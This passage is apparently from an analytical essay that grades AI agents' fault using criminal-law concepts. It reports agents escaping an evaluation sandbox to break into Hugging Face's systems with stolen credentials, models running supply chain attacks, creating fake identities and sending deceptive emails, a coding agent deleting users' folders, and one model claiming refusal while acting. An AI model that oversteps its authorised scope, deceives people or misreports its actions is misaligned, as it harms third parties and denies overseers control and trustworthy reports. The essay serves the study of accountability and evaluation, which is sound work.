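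It is harder to say what the model as a whole knows. Every run uses the same weights, but a copy in one control room does not observe what the copies elsewhere are doing, so the model may not hold any belief about the combined risk. A run that had the deployment figures could work out that some copy would almost certainly cause an outage. But it would learn nothing new about the risk to its own line, and declining to reroute would lower the expected number of outages by only one ten-thousandth. One could treat the shared policy as the act, since copies of a model tend to behave alike, but the copies did not choose that policy, which training produced and the developer released.

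A single agent that keeps its memory, by contrast, is in much the same position as the careful contractor if it reroutes power 50,000 times on one grid and logs the results. It can see the total and could change its own behavior.

The developer, who sees the totals, has statistical knowledge that outages will happen. Whether this counts against it depends on the risk of each rerouting. Fifty thousand reroutings, each with a 1 in 10,000 risk of an outage, gain 250,000 units and lose about 5,000, so the developer resembles the contractor who supplies harnesses. If it releases agent C, which accepts a 20% risk each time, an outage becomes more than 99% likely after only 21 reroutings, which gain 105 units and lose about 4,200. A developer that knew this and left C running would be closer to the gunman.

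The arithmetic assumes that the harms are independent, but harms caused by copies of one model may not be. Suppose the 1 in 10,000 is instead the chance that the model has misunderstood how the grid works, in which case every rerouting causes an outage. The expected number of outages in 50,000 actions is still five, but the chance of at least one is only 0.01%, because either all the actions cause outages or none do. Unlike the contractor, a developer facing that risk does not know that harm will occur, even though the possible disaster is far worse.

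Developers must also estimate the rate, usually from tests. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, a developer that runs 10,000 tests has a 37% chance of seeing no harm. If it sees none, it can rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3 in 10,000. If it then thinks the rate is equally likely to be 1 in 10,000 or zero, it will put the chance of at least one harm over 50,000 actions at about 50%, so it doesn't know that harm will follow. It will learn that from the incident logs after release, when the harm has already begun.

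A company can hold those logs without any employee having read them. Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, argues that what a company knows should depend on how cheaply and reliably its systems can establish a fact. Courts have traditionally either looked for the knowledge of the people who direct the company or, more expansively, pooled what its various employees know. Perrier's score for a fact combines the cost of a search with its error rate:

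> score = (1 − total error rate) / (1 + expected cost / reference cost)

The company counts as knowing a fact if its best available method for finding it scores above a threshold that depends on the context. Suppose the reference cost is an hour, and a one-minute search of the incident logs would reveal the outage rate with a total error of 6%. The score is about 0.92. If the records were on paper and took 160 hours to go through, the score would be below 0.01. With a threshold of 0.9, the company counts as knowing the rate in the first case but not in the second.

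One merit of the proposal is that a developer could no longer plead ignorance of something a query would have shown. Perrier suggests that a decision not to run such a query could be evidence of wilful blindness. But the score combines the speed of a search with its reliability, which the law separates. A perfectly reliable search that takes an hour scores 0.5, and so does an instant one that is wrong half the time, although nobody should believe the second. The score is also high for a fact that nobody in the company has looked up, which is closer to what the company should have known than to awareness. And because the score measures access to a fact rather than the probability of harm, a company could score 0.92 on the fact that its outage rate is tiny. Perrier illustrates the model with toy simulations, which cannot show whether courts or companies could agree on the inputs.

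### Which number is the model's credence

The power-grid example gave each of its five agents a single credence. With a real language model, an investigator could obtain at least three. They could ask the model for the probability of an outage, ask it many times whether an outage will happen and count how often it says yes, or train a probe to estimate its credence from its internal activations. Suppose these methods give 0.1%, 20% and 97%. Given the stakes in the example, the same act would count as faultless, reckless or knowing, depending on the method.

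None of these numbers is obviously the right one. Training shapes a stated probability along with the rest of the model's writing. Repeated sampling measures how much the answers vary, which is not quite the same as doubt, since a model that has absorbed a popular myth may repeat it every time. The variation also depends on temperature, a setting the operator can change to make the model's choice of words more or less random. A probe may find information that has no effect on what the model does, and its figure depends partly on the examples used to train the probe.

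Published measurements suggest that a model's stated confidence in an answer often differs from how frequently it gives that answer when asked repeatedly. In *Measuring Short-Form Factuality in Large Language Models* (2024), Wei and colleagues at OpenAI put over 4,000 short factual questions to four of the company's models, GPT-4o, o1-preview and a smaller version of each. They asked the models to state their confidence from 0 to 100%, and separately asked each question 100 times. Higher stated confidence went with higher accuracy, but all four models overstated their accuracy. The frequency of an answer was a better guide, and for o1-preview it roughly matched the chance that the answer was correct. On that evidence, an investigator with access only to a model's outputs should rely on how often it repeats an answer rather than on the confidence it states.

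Models were much more overconfident on *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan and colleagues, 2025), a set of about 2,500 very hard academic questions. The models tested at its release, including GPT-4o, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, got fewer than one in ten right, and their calibration errors, which measure the typical gap between confidence and accuracy, were above 70 percentage points. The errors were this large partly because the organisers kept questions that leading models had already failed, so the results show how models behave on questions that are too hard for them rather than how well calibrated they usually are.

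Internal measurements can differ from both kinds of output. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman et al., 2025) tested three small open-weight models on factual questions, measuring how often right answers ranked above wrong ones. It compared rankings based on the probabilities each model gave to the text with rankings from a probe of the model's internal states. The probe did better by 40% on average. For some questions, it ranked every right answer above every wrong one, yet the model did not produce a right answer in 1,000 attempts. If the same can happen with a safety-relevant fact, sampling could clear a system that had the information. However, a method can rank answers correctly without assigning them accurate probabilities, so the result does not show how confident the model was in any of them.

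Answering factual questions also differs from judging what one's own actions will do. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) came closer to testing that judgement in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, where they asked models to predict whether they would succeed at a task. All the models were overconfident, though most could tell easier tasks from harder ones better than chance. On tasks with many steps, several leading models became more overconfident as they progressed. Such an agent would underestimate the risk of failure most at the end of a long task, and grading it by its own estimate would then make its conduct look more innocent than grading it by an accurate one.

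These studies tested models from 2024 and 2025, and none of them measured a model's credence that its action would harm someone. An experiment could measure this by running an agent on a simulated grid where the experimenters control how often the line fails, and comparing all three numbers with the true rate. It would work well near the threshold for knowledge, since 100 runs are usually enough to tell a 99% risk from an 80% one. Small risks would need many more runs. At a risk of 1 in 10,000, a thousand runs would probably produce no outage, and the experimenters could not tell a well-calibrated agent from one that was wrong by a factor of five.

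An investigator can also infer an agent's probability estimate from its choices. An agent that reroutes for a gain of 5 when an outage would mean a loss of 500, but refuses when the loss would be 1,000, behaves as though the chance of an outage were between 0.5% and 1%. This estimate has the advantage of being the one the agent acts on, but inferring it requires knowing how much the agent cares about outages. B, which doesn't care, would reroute however large the loss and so appear to think an outage almost impossible. Barkan and colleagues found that their models' decisions were roughly rational given the models' own probability estimates, which is some reason to take stated estimates seriously, at least when a model has no motive to distort them.

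Under section 2.02(7) of the *Model Penal Code*, an actual belief that a fact does not exist defeats knowledge of it. This exception helps when measures of what a model believes about an existing fact conflict. Suppose a probe puts the chance that a power line is faulty at 97%, but the model writes that the line is sound. If the model also loads the line when the stakes are high and it has every reason to avoid an outage, it acts as if it believed the line was sound, which supports applying the exception. If it instead quietly routes power around the line whenever an outage would set back its own goals, the probe's figure is the better guide to what it believes.

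## Recklessness: seeing a risk and going ahead

Agent C put the chance of an outage at 20% and rerouted the power anyway. No plausible threshold for knowledge is that low, so C's grade of fault depends on whether it was reckless. Recklessness requires awareness of a substantial risk, no good reason for taking it, and a gross departure from proper conduct.

### What the definition requires

A person can be aware of a risk without agreeing that it is too high. Suppose a builder knows that his scaffold is missing bolts and that people walk under it all day, but thinks the danger is acceptable because bolts are expensive. Under the American Law Institute's commentary on the Code, the jury looks at the risk from the builder's point of view and considers how far he was aware of the facts that made it substantial and unjustified. The jury then decides for itself whether he deserves condemnation,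 so his low regard for passers-by is no defence. An AI agent that judges the odds and the stakes correctly but concludes that the risk is worth taking can be reckless in the same way.

Whether a risk is justified, as the surgeon's was, depends on what the person taking it knows. If an agent overloads a line to gain 5 units, not knowing that the extra power will keep a hospital running, the benefit to the hospital does not help justify the risk.

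C's conduct easily meets these conditions. On C's own estimate, rerouting without checking is worth 5 − 200 = −195 units, and leaving the power alone is worth 0. C could have checked the maintenance records, at a loss of 0.5 units, and rerouted only if they were clear. If the records always show any fault that exists, that plan is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.5 = 3.5 units. C could have had most of the gain safely, but it took a one-in-five chance of a blackout instead. Its choice would be defensible if leaving the power alone would have caused a 300-unit failure elsewhere and there was no time to check.

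The requirement of a gross departure matters more at lower probabilities. At 1%, the expected loss is 10, twice the gain. Rerouting is then a poor choice, but a jury might not think it bad enough to be criminal. At 5%, the expected loss is ten times the gain. The Code gives no ratio, so a developer that wanted its reviewers to agree would have to choose one.

C's choice is also some evidence of its priorities. An agent that maximises its expected gain will reroute at a 20% risk only if it counts an outage as a loss of less than 25 units, a fortieth of the true figure. If C counts it as 20, it would refuse to reroute if it were 99% sure of an outage, because it would expect to lose 19.8 units to gain 5. If C counts it as 1, it would go ahead at any probability, and differs from B only because the line it met was less dangerous. Both versions of C are reckless, but the second is more dangerous.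 A developer could tell them apart by running the agent again with the fault made obvious.

### Whether an agent must notice the risk

English courts spent almost fifty years disagreeing about whether a person who never thinks of a risk can be reckless. In *R v Cunningham* (1957), a man had torn a gas meter off a cellar wall to steal the money in it. Gas seeped into the house next door and partly asphyxiated a woman. The trial judge told the jury that "maliciously" meant wickedly. The Court of Criminal Appeal quashed the conviction because the jury should have considered whether the man foresaw that his act might cause that kind of harm and went ahead anyway.

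The House of Lords took a broader view in *R v Caldwell* in 1981. Caldwell, who had a grievance against a hotel owner, got drunk and set fire to the hotel. He said it had not occurred to him that the guests might be in danger. The Lords held that, in cases of criminal damage, a person is reckless if he creates an obvious risk and gives no thought to it. Lord Diplock argued that failing to think about a risk can be as blameworthy as seeing it and taking it, and that juries could not realistically be expected to tell the two apart.

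The rule worked badly for people who could not have seen the risk. In *Elliott v C*, a fourteen-year-old girl with learning difficulties burned down a shed. The magistrates acquitted her because the danger would not have been obvious to her even if she had thought about it, but a higher court held that it only had to be obvious to a reasonably prudent person. The Lords abandoned the rule in 2003 in *R v G*, a case in which two boys aged eleven and twelve had set fire to newspapers behind a shop and caused about £1 million of damage. Lord Bingham thought that someone who genuinely fails to perceive a risk may be stupid or unimaginative, but should not be convicted of a serious crime for that. A defendant is now reckless only if he is aware of the risk and it is unreasonable to take it in the circumstances he knows of. Unlike the Code, the English test does not require a substantial risk or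 a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would act, so an agent that rerouted at a 1% risk might be reckless in England but not under the Code.

The objection to the *Caldwell* rule in *R v G* also applies to AI systems, since the rule would judge a small model by what a much more capable one would have noticed. The rule would also hide whether a model failed to recognise a danger or recognised it and proceeded, and those two failures need different training to correct. Its advantage is that reviewers wouldn't have to determine whether the model weighed a risk silently or never represented it, which they often can't do because the logs may not mention the risk.

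*R v Parker* (1977) offers a middle way. A man in a temper slammed down the receiver of a public telephone and broke it. The court held that he was reckless if he had closed his mind to an obvious risk, reasoning that someone who does so must in some sense already know about it. A further problem for machines is whether disregard must be conscious in the way human experience is. Under *Parker*, though, a reviewer could infer awareness from a model's internal activations, or from precautions that only make sense if it had recognized the danger, even when its written reasoning never mentions that danger.

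### What the agents that attacked Hugging Face understood

In July 2026, many AI agents wrote down that they were exceeding their authority, so there was no need to infer awareness from silence. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Each agent has to retrieve a hidden string, the flag, by exploiting a specified weakness in a program. Agents that should have been isolated reached the internet and then the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI states in its August 2026 technical report that the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

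OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety lab Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts that included the chain of thought, and on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged on an improvised message board. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95% of the attackers ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

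Many of the agents had impossible tasks. According to OpenAI, 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. The agents had worked out what the flags must be, but believed that a grader would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They hoped to find clues on Hugging Face about how the grader worked. An automated analysis detected this motive in 97 of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. OpenAI had set up no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. But recklessness depends on what an agent believed, and these agents believed they could gain at most a pass on a test.

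The agents' reasoning leaves little doubt that many knew they had no permission. One wrote that the user "only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Another recognised that the attack was "outside intended scope", then noted "task impossible, peers doing it" and decided to continue. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that had concluded attacking Hugging Face was part of the task.

A few agents did act on their doubts. One decided that the activity was malicious and stayed out of it. Another obtained a key that could reboot or delete Hugging Face's machines but did not use it because of the ethical risk, although it went on using stolen credentials. A third asked the board whether it could email the owner of a dataset, and dropped the idea when another agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person into giving access). These cases suggest that the model could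 restrain itself on ethical grounds but seldom did. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered telling a human what was going on, and none of them acted on the idea.

OpenAI describes the agents' actions as "a byproduct" of their attempts to solve the evaluations, which is too generous in legal terms. The agents' plan required them to get into Hugging Face's systems, so they entered purposely, just as the man who bribed the mayor intended the corruption he needed for his exposé. The agents that noted they lacked authority also acted knowingly in that respect. An agent that wondered whether the attack was in scope and joined without finding out would have been reckless about its authority.

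Recklessness better describes how the agents treated the damage that might follow, such as disruption to Hugging Face's service or harm to its customers. The agent that refused to touch the running machines had evidently seen a risk of disruption, and it was not reckless about that risk because it held off. There is much less evidence about what the other agents expected to happen to Hugging Face. A month before Wijk and colleagues published, Fortune (2026) quoted a Hugging Face employee as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That is compatible with the transcripts, since a trespasser need not want to break anything, but Fortune's conclusion that the AI did not know it was hacking is much harder to reconcile with them.

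The finding that agents understood the limits of their task comes from a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts. If none of 30 randomly chosen agents believed that the attack was part of the task, one can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 10% of all 700 agents believed it, which allows for almost 70. Wijk and colleagues also had to leave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models they were investigating, and noticed that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reviewing. OpenAI allowed them to publish only thirty verbatim extracts of reasoning, so they paraphrased others. The grade is therefore secure for the agents they quote but less so for all 700.

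### The AI Security Institute's out-of-scope attacks

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, later looked for similar behaviour in a simulation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports the results for a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model that OpenAI began releasing in September 2026. Astra completed a supply chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for the older GPT-5.5. Astra also invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews.

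These percentages count only completed attacks, so they reflect both willingness and skill, and GPT-5.5's zero may partly reflect a lack of ability. The Institute had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, an Italian news report, the model proposed its attack after receiving a summary of earlier failed attempts, so it already had reason to think the permitted route would not work. The 29.2% therefore does not estimate how often Astra would attack third parties while working for ordinary customers.

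It is also not comparable with the Institute's earlier finding that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of cybersecurity tests. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) explains that this figure covers any out-of-scope or prohibited action taken to achieve the goal. OpenAI's own tests rank the two models the other way round. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI's finding that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. In Astra's system card, which describes its safety testing, OpenAI also calls it better than Sol at staying within authorised scope. How often a model oversteps seems to depend heavily on the test, and in any case a rate cannot determine the grade of fault in a particular run.

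Astra's conduct before attacking is more useful for that purpose. It often asked for permission, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. By asking, it showed that it was aware it might not be authorised, and it disregarded that possibility by relying on an answer it thought no person had written, which is recklessness about a circumstance. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked, so there is less evidence of what they understood, but it would be perverse to count their silence in their favour.

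After the Institute rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets. Its fault in those runs looks more like knowledge than recklessness. Astra sometimes argued that an attack was not dangerous or not forbidden. If it really believed this, its grade of fault would depend on how the law treats mistakes.

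Astra may also have suspected that nothing it attacked was real, which the Institute considers the main limitation of its results. Such a suspicion lowers the risk but doesn't necessarily excuse the agent. Suppose an attack would do 1,000 units of harm if the target were real, and passing the test is worth 5 units. An agent that is 95% sure it is in a simulation still expects to do 50 units of harm. It would have to be more than 99.5% sure for the attack to be worthwhile.

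In another of the Institute's tests, agents had to attack simulated networks but had access to the live internet. The prompt named the networks that were in scope and several systems that were not, according to OpenAI's post on outside evaluations. The Institute identified 19 unsanctioned actions against real targets. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) attributes 17 of them to Anthropic's Mythos and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. The researchers traced the 19 actions to a few connected behaviours, so they are not 19 independent pieces of evidence. In a statement quoted in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried*, the Institute said that it could not yet be certain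 when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world.

The table grades only the agents' conduct and leaves the liability of OpenAI and other companies aside.

| Case | Element | Grade | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face agents that joined the attack | entering the systems without permission | purpose for the entry, knowledge of the lack of permission | high for the agents quoted, moderate for the rest |
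| Hugging Face agents that joined the attack | damage to the service and its customers | recklessness, or negligence if they never considered it | low |
| Agent that held off from deleting machines | disruption from deleting them | no fault | moderate |
| Astra, relying on an automated reply | lack of permission | recklessness | moderate |
| Astra, told that only local systems were in scope | lack of permission | knowledge | low to moderate |
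| Mythos and Sol on the live internet | harm to real people and projects | recklessness or higher, if they thought the targets might be real | low |

### Whether one grade would be enough

The legal theorists Larry Alexander and Kimberly Kessler Ferzan argue in *Crime and Culpability* (2009) that recklessness, properly understood, covers all culpable conduct. In their view, a person is culpable when he chooses to impose a risk on others that his reasons do not justify, given how large he believes the risk is. Someone who knowingly causes harm has imposed a risk that he believes is almost certain to result in harm. Someone who acts with the purpose of causing harm has an especially bad reason for imposing the risk. Either way, the question is whether he gave too little weight to other people's interests.

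Alexander and Ferzan drop the requirement that the risk be substantial, because it is culpable to expose a stranger to even a tiny chance of death for fun. They also reject negligence as a ground for punishment, since someone who is unaware of a risk has not chosen to impose it. They hold that a person deserves as much blame for a reckless act that happens to do no harm as for one that kills, because people control their choices but not the outcomes.

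Their account changes how some of the power-grid agents compare. A is clearly culpable for attempting sabotage even if it thinks the attempt has a 1% chance of working, whereas Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure gave it a degree of blame of only 0.01. B and C differ only in degree. D seemed negligent at first, but it knew that skipping the check carried a small risk, so Alexander and Ferzan would have reason to call it slightly reckless. An agent that never thought of the risk would not be at fault at all. C would be just as culpable if the line had held, which makes the account useful to a developer that wants to learn from near misses.

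One objection is that what a person wants and what he believes are separate dimensions of fault, as Simons argued in *Rethinking Mental States* (1992). It is unclear how much extra risk C would have to take for that to be as bad as A's aim. Alexander and Ferzan can reply that the aim already counts among the agent's reasons, but they then need a way to weigh a very bad reason against a very large risk. The *Model Penal Code* avoids the problem, rather crudely, by ranking purpose first.

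Another objection is that people tempted to do something dangerous often misjudge whether the risk is justified. This is one reason the law forbids entering other people's computer systems even when the entry does no harm. A Hugging Face agent might have calculated, perhaps correctly, that copying one file would hurt nobody. It would still have broken a limit that its developer had good reason to set, since the developer cannot check every agent's calculations in advance. A classification should therefore record whether an agent knew it was exceeding its authority separately from how much harm it expected.

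Other theorists, notably Michael Moore, believe that causing harm makes a person more blameworthy. That dispute matters a great deal for punishment but very little for sorting AI incidents, because an agent's disposition is the same whether or not harm results.

### Moving the line from knowledge to awareness of risk

DeepMind's scheme could use Alexander and Ferzan's insight without abolishing the other grades. Harm would count as misalignment if the system was aware of a substantial and unjustified risk of causing harm that its developer did not intend. C would then be misaligned, and so would Astra if it relied on an automated reply to launch an attack and the attack did harm.

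Shah and colleagues grouped risks by remedy, which puts C with misalignment. A developer can often prevent mistakes by giving the system better information, but more facts about transmission lines would not have helped C, because it already had a usable estimate and gave the outage too little weight.

Drawing the line at knowledge also benefits an agent that stays uncertain. Astra could have insisted on an answer from a person, but if the answer had been no, any later attack would have been knowing. Under the plain wording, because it didn't find out, the harm looks more like a mistake.

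The Hugging Face incident shows another problem with the plain wording, which requires the system to cause harm knowingly. If the intrusion itself counts as harm, the agents that recognised they lacked authority meet the test. If harm means damage to the service or its customers, some of them probably did not know they would cause any, and a deliberate break-in by hundreds of agents would not count as misalignment. Yet OpenAI called the agents' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

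But useful agents take risks constantly. A coding agent that changes a program without running every test risks breaking it, and its user would often want it to take that risk. If it misjudges the trade-off badly, the wider definition could put it in the same category as a system that plots against its developers. The requirement that the risk be unjustified is meant to exclude ordinary misjudgements, but somebody has to decide what is justified. A developer can reduce disagreement about this by stating in advance how much risk its agents may accept, and for what benefits.

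The argument from remedies also has a weakness, because instructions can sometimes fix recklessness, much as information can fix a mistake. OpenAI found that using the system prompt and supporting software from its commercial products could cut the tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tests by more than a hundredfold. But a prompt may only suppress a disposition that training has left in place, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running without those safeguards.

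Here too, penalising high estimates of risk in training might lead agents to stop mentioning the risks they take, which would make reckless agents look merely careless.

The case for moving the line is still stronger, because an agent that sees a serious risk and takes it for a trivial gain has a defect that better information will not reliably fix. The developer would still need to record the grade of fault beside the label, so that a coding agent that cut a corner is not grouped with one that planned a break-in.

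## Negligence: what a model should have known

An agent that fails to notice a risk is not reckless, but it may be negligent if it should have noticed. In July 2026 several users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, lost files to what may have been a lapse of this kind. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), explained that most of the deletions happened when the user had given the model, GPT-5.6, full access to the machine without a sandbox. The model tried to make HOME, the setting that tells programs where the user's own folder is, point to a temporary folder, and then deleted the user's real folder. Sottiaux called this an "honest mistake". It may well have been, but an honest mistake can still be negligent, and the phrase leaves open whether the model should have checked before deleting anything.

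### The reasonable person

To decide whether someone should have noticed a risk, a court compares him with a reasonable person in the same position. Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, argues that researchers should build AI systems to meet the same standard, and illustrates it with *Vaughan v. Menlove*, an English civil case of 1837. A man built a haystack beside his neighbour's land. The neighbour told him repeatedly that it could catch fire, and he said he would chance it. The stack burned, along with the neighbour's property. He argued that he was not intelligent enough to have foreseen this, but the court made him pay, because a reasonable person would have taken precautions. The reasonable person can also be more careful than the average person, since a reasonable driver doesn't text at the wheel even though plenty of drivers sometimes do.

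A reasonable person has to foresee the kind of harm, but not exactly how it will happen. In a 1949 Mississippi case, which Rane also describes, a young man was cleaning coin-operated machines with gasoline in a room with a lighted heater. A rat ran out of a machine, caught fire at the heater and ran back in, and the machine exploded. The company was liable because an explosion was foreseeable, even though the rat's part in it was not. By the same reasoning, an agent that deletes a folder need not foresee that it holds the only copy of somebody's thesis. It is enough that the agent should have foreseen that the folder might hold something its owner could not replace.

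The *Model Penal Code* sets the standard of care as what a reasonable person would do "in the actor's situation", a phrase the drafters admitted was ambiguous. According to their commentary, a jury should allow for blindness or a heart attack but not for low intelligence or a bad temper.

Some theorists, such as Alexander and Ferzan, think that people don't deserve punishment for something that never crossed their minds. The English lawyer J. W. C. Turner likewise held that someone whose mind was blank did not have a guilty mind. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied in a 1961 essay that people can usually control their attention much as they control their limbs. A lifeguard who reads a novel on duty while a swimmer drowns never decided to let the swimmer drown, but she could have looked up, and few people would accept "I didn't think" as an excuse.

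Hart thought it fair to punish negligence on two conditions. The defendant must have failed to take precautions that a reasonable person with normal capacities would have taken, and he must have had the mental and physical capacity to take them. Without the second condition, the law can punish people for being unable to do better. That may have happened in *State v. Williams*, a Washington case of 1971. Two parents with little schooling thought their baby had an ordinary toothache, but he had an abscess that killed him. The court upheld their manslaughter convictions because reasonably prudent parents would have gone to a doctor, and under that standard it did not matter whether these parents could have recognised the danger.

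Hart's condition is easier to test on a model than on a person. Nobody can recreate the week in which the baby fell ill, but an investigator can often recover the text a model was given and run the model on it a hundred times.

Hart's condition that the defendant could have acted otherwise makes sense only if "could" refers to a general ability, in the way that a driver who normally spots oncoming cars could have spotted this one. On a stricter reading, a sceptic could object that a defendant, exactly as he was at that moment, could never have acted otherwise. The same would be true of every model, since the same input produces nearly the same output every time if the operator turns off random sampling. To test a model's general ability, an evaluator can vary something that ought not to matter, such as the random sampling or the names of the files, and count how often the model notices the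 danger.

### What the maintenance records were worth to D and E

Agent D rerouted the power without checking the maintenance records, while agent E checked them first. American courts have a rough formula for when a precaution is worth taking, which comes from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose with nobody on board. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a paper on crimes that AI agents commit or organise, gives it as P × L > B, meaning that a person is negligent if the probability of the harm times the size of the loss exceeds the burden of preventing it. The paper adds that scholars dispute this view. One common objection is that it lets a person trade a stranger's safety against his own convenience.

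By the formula, D should have spent 0.5 on the check to remove an expected loss of 1.

That holds only if the records show every fault. If they show only half, the check removes half of the expected loss. It is then worth 0.5, the same as it costs, so D could reasonably skip it. D's fault therefore depends on what it knew, or could easily have found out, about the quality of the records.

After finding nothing in the records, E still put the chance of an outage at 0.1%. If the records show half of all faults, E's estimate before checking them must have been about 0.2%. Checking them was therefore worth about 1 unit to E and cost 0.5. Even if E could also have sent an engineer to inspect the line at a cost of 20, a reasonable agent would not have spent that much to remove an expected loss of 1. So E took reasonable care, although its line burned out.

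D's lapse made it worse off by only half a unit on average, which is hardly a gross deviation. But over 10,000 such choices, a model with D's habits would save 5,000 units by never checking and cause about ten outages, losing 10,000 units. A developer therefore has good reason to correct the habit, even though no jury would convict for it.

Reviewers are likely to judge D too harshly because they know that the records would have shown a fault this time. D estimated that the records would show no fault 999 times in a thousand. Rane notes that American courts judge a police officer's use of force from the position of a reasonable officer on the scene, without the benefit of hindsight. Reviewers of AI incidents also need to set hindsight aside.

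### Testing what a model should have known

For a model, "should have known" breaks down into questions that an investigator can answer, at least roughly.

| Question | How to test it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Was the fact in its context? | Search the text the model had received before it acted | A line buried in a long log is easy to miss |
| Had it learned the relevant rule in training? | Ask the general question in a fresh session | A model can know a rule and fail to recognise a case of it |
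| Was the fact one tool call away? | Find the cheapest command that would have shown it | Hindsight makes the right command look obvious |
| Would it notice on another attempt? | Restore the context and run it many times | A run can avoid the harm by luck |
| Would it notice if told to check? | Add the same general reminder to risky and harmless tasks | A pointed reminder gives the answer away |
| Would a comparable model notice? | Run other models on the same context | They may share the blind spot |

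In the Codex deletions, the model could not have learned from training where HOME pointed on a particular machine at a particular moment, but it could have found out with almost no effort by running a command that prints the setting. GPT-5.6 presumably also knew that the deletion was permanent, since this is among the first warnings any manual gives about such commands. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* reports a similar case, in which the model wiped a developer's live database and said afterwards that it "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests". Reading the database's address first would probably have prevented that.

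The information was therefore easy to get in both cases. The evidence on ability is weaker. According to The Decoder, OpenAI says the file deletions are extremely rare, which suggests that the model normally handles the setting correctly. But they may also be rare because few users run it with full access and no sandbox. Restoring and rerunning a few of the failed sessions would distinguish between the two explanations.

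### Whether agents check before they act

Researchers have run several of the tests in the table on a larger scale. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares what models know about a danger with what they do about it. It uses 328 sessions in which an agent had done something risky with simulated tools, such as deleting a user's files to free disk space without checking whether they mattered. The researchers made three tests from each session. The first described the situation in general terms and asked the model whether the action was risky. The second asked the same question about the actual record of the session. In the third, the model had to continue the session from just before the risky step.

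Models recognised the general danger more than 98% of the time and the danger in the actual record 78% of the time on average. When they had to act, none of them behaved safely in more than 26% of cases. The 98% is weak evidence, because every case was risky and a model that always answered yes would have scored 100%. The gap between recognising a danger in the record and avoiding it is still large, and it did not shrink in more capable models.

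Tang and colleagues then tried reminders. Across eight models, the average rate of safe behaviour rose from 14% to 45% when the prompt included safety guidelines. It reached 69% when a second copy of the same model reviewed each proposed action, using a plain description of the situation. The models' weights had not changed, so in many of these cases the agent had the ability but had not used it. Some of the remaining failures may reflect inability, but the test was also strict, since an agent passed only with the highest possible safety score. The models date from 2023 to early 2025, and newer ones might do better.

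*SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen newer models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, on 716 programming tasks in isolated workspaces. In 241 of the tasks, the user's request was reasonable, but something in the workspace, such as a code comment or a configuration file, showed that carrying it out directly would be dangerous. Resetting a database, for example, is routine on a test machine but disastrous on a live one. Excluding runs in which the agent wasn't capable of doing the task, the models caused or recommended something harmful in 82.5% of these cases, with rates of 63.1% for Opus 4.6 and 66.5% for GPT-5.4. Changing the software that runs the agent made little difference on a sample of the tasks, so the problem seems to lie in the models.

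The information was in the context or one file away, so one would expect a careful agent to do well. However, the 82.5% figure combines agents that never opened the file with agents that read the warning and carried on. Agents in the second group were reckless rather than negligent if the warning registered.

Repeated attempts give the best evidence on capacity. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) ran nine models on twenty office tasks, many times each, for 2,128 runs in total. After every run, a program compared the database with its starting state and recorded any irreversible change outside the agent's remit as damage. In one task, the agent had to prepare a change that needed a committee's approval, and should then have stopped and waited. Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, made the change without approval in 12 of 16 runs. Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the study, did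 so in 5 of 32.

No model did damage in every run of any task. This seems to count against the models under Hart's capacity condition, because each one at least sometimes avoided the harm it had caused in other runs. But it is not conclusive, because a run was also clean if the agent got confused halfway and never reached the approval step. The evidence of ability is also much weaker for a model that stops in 4 out of 16 runs than for one that stops in 27 out of 32. Khurdi also found that one family of models made the forbidden change while stating that it had refused, so a reviewer who read only the transcripts would have wrongly concluded that the agent had taken care.

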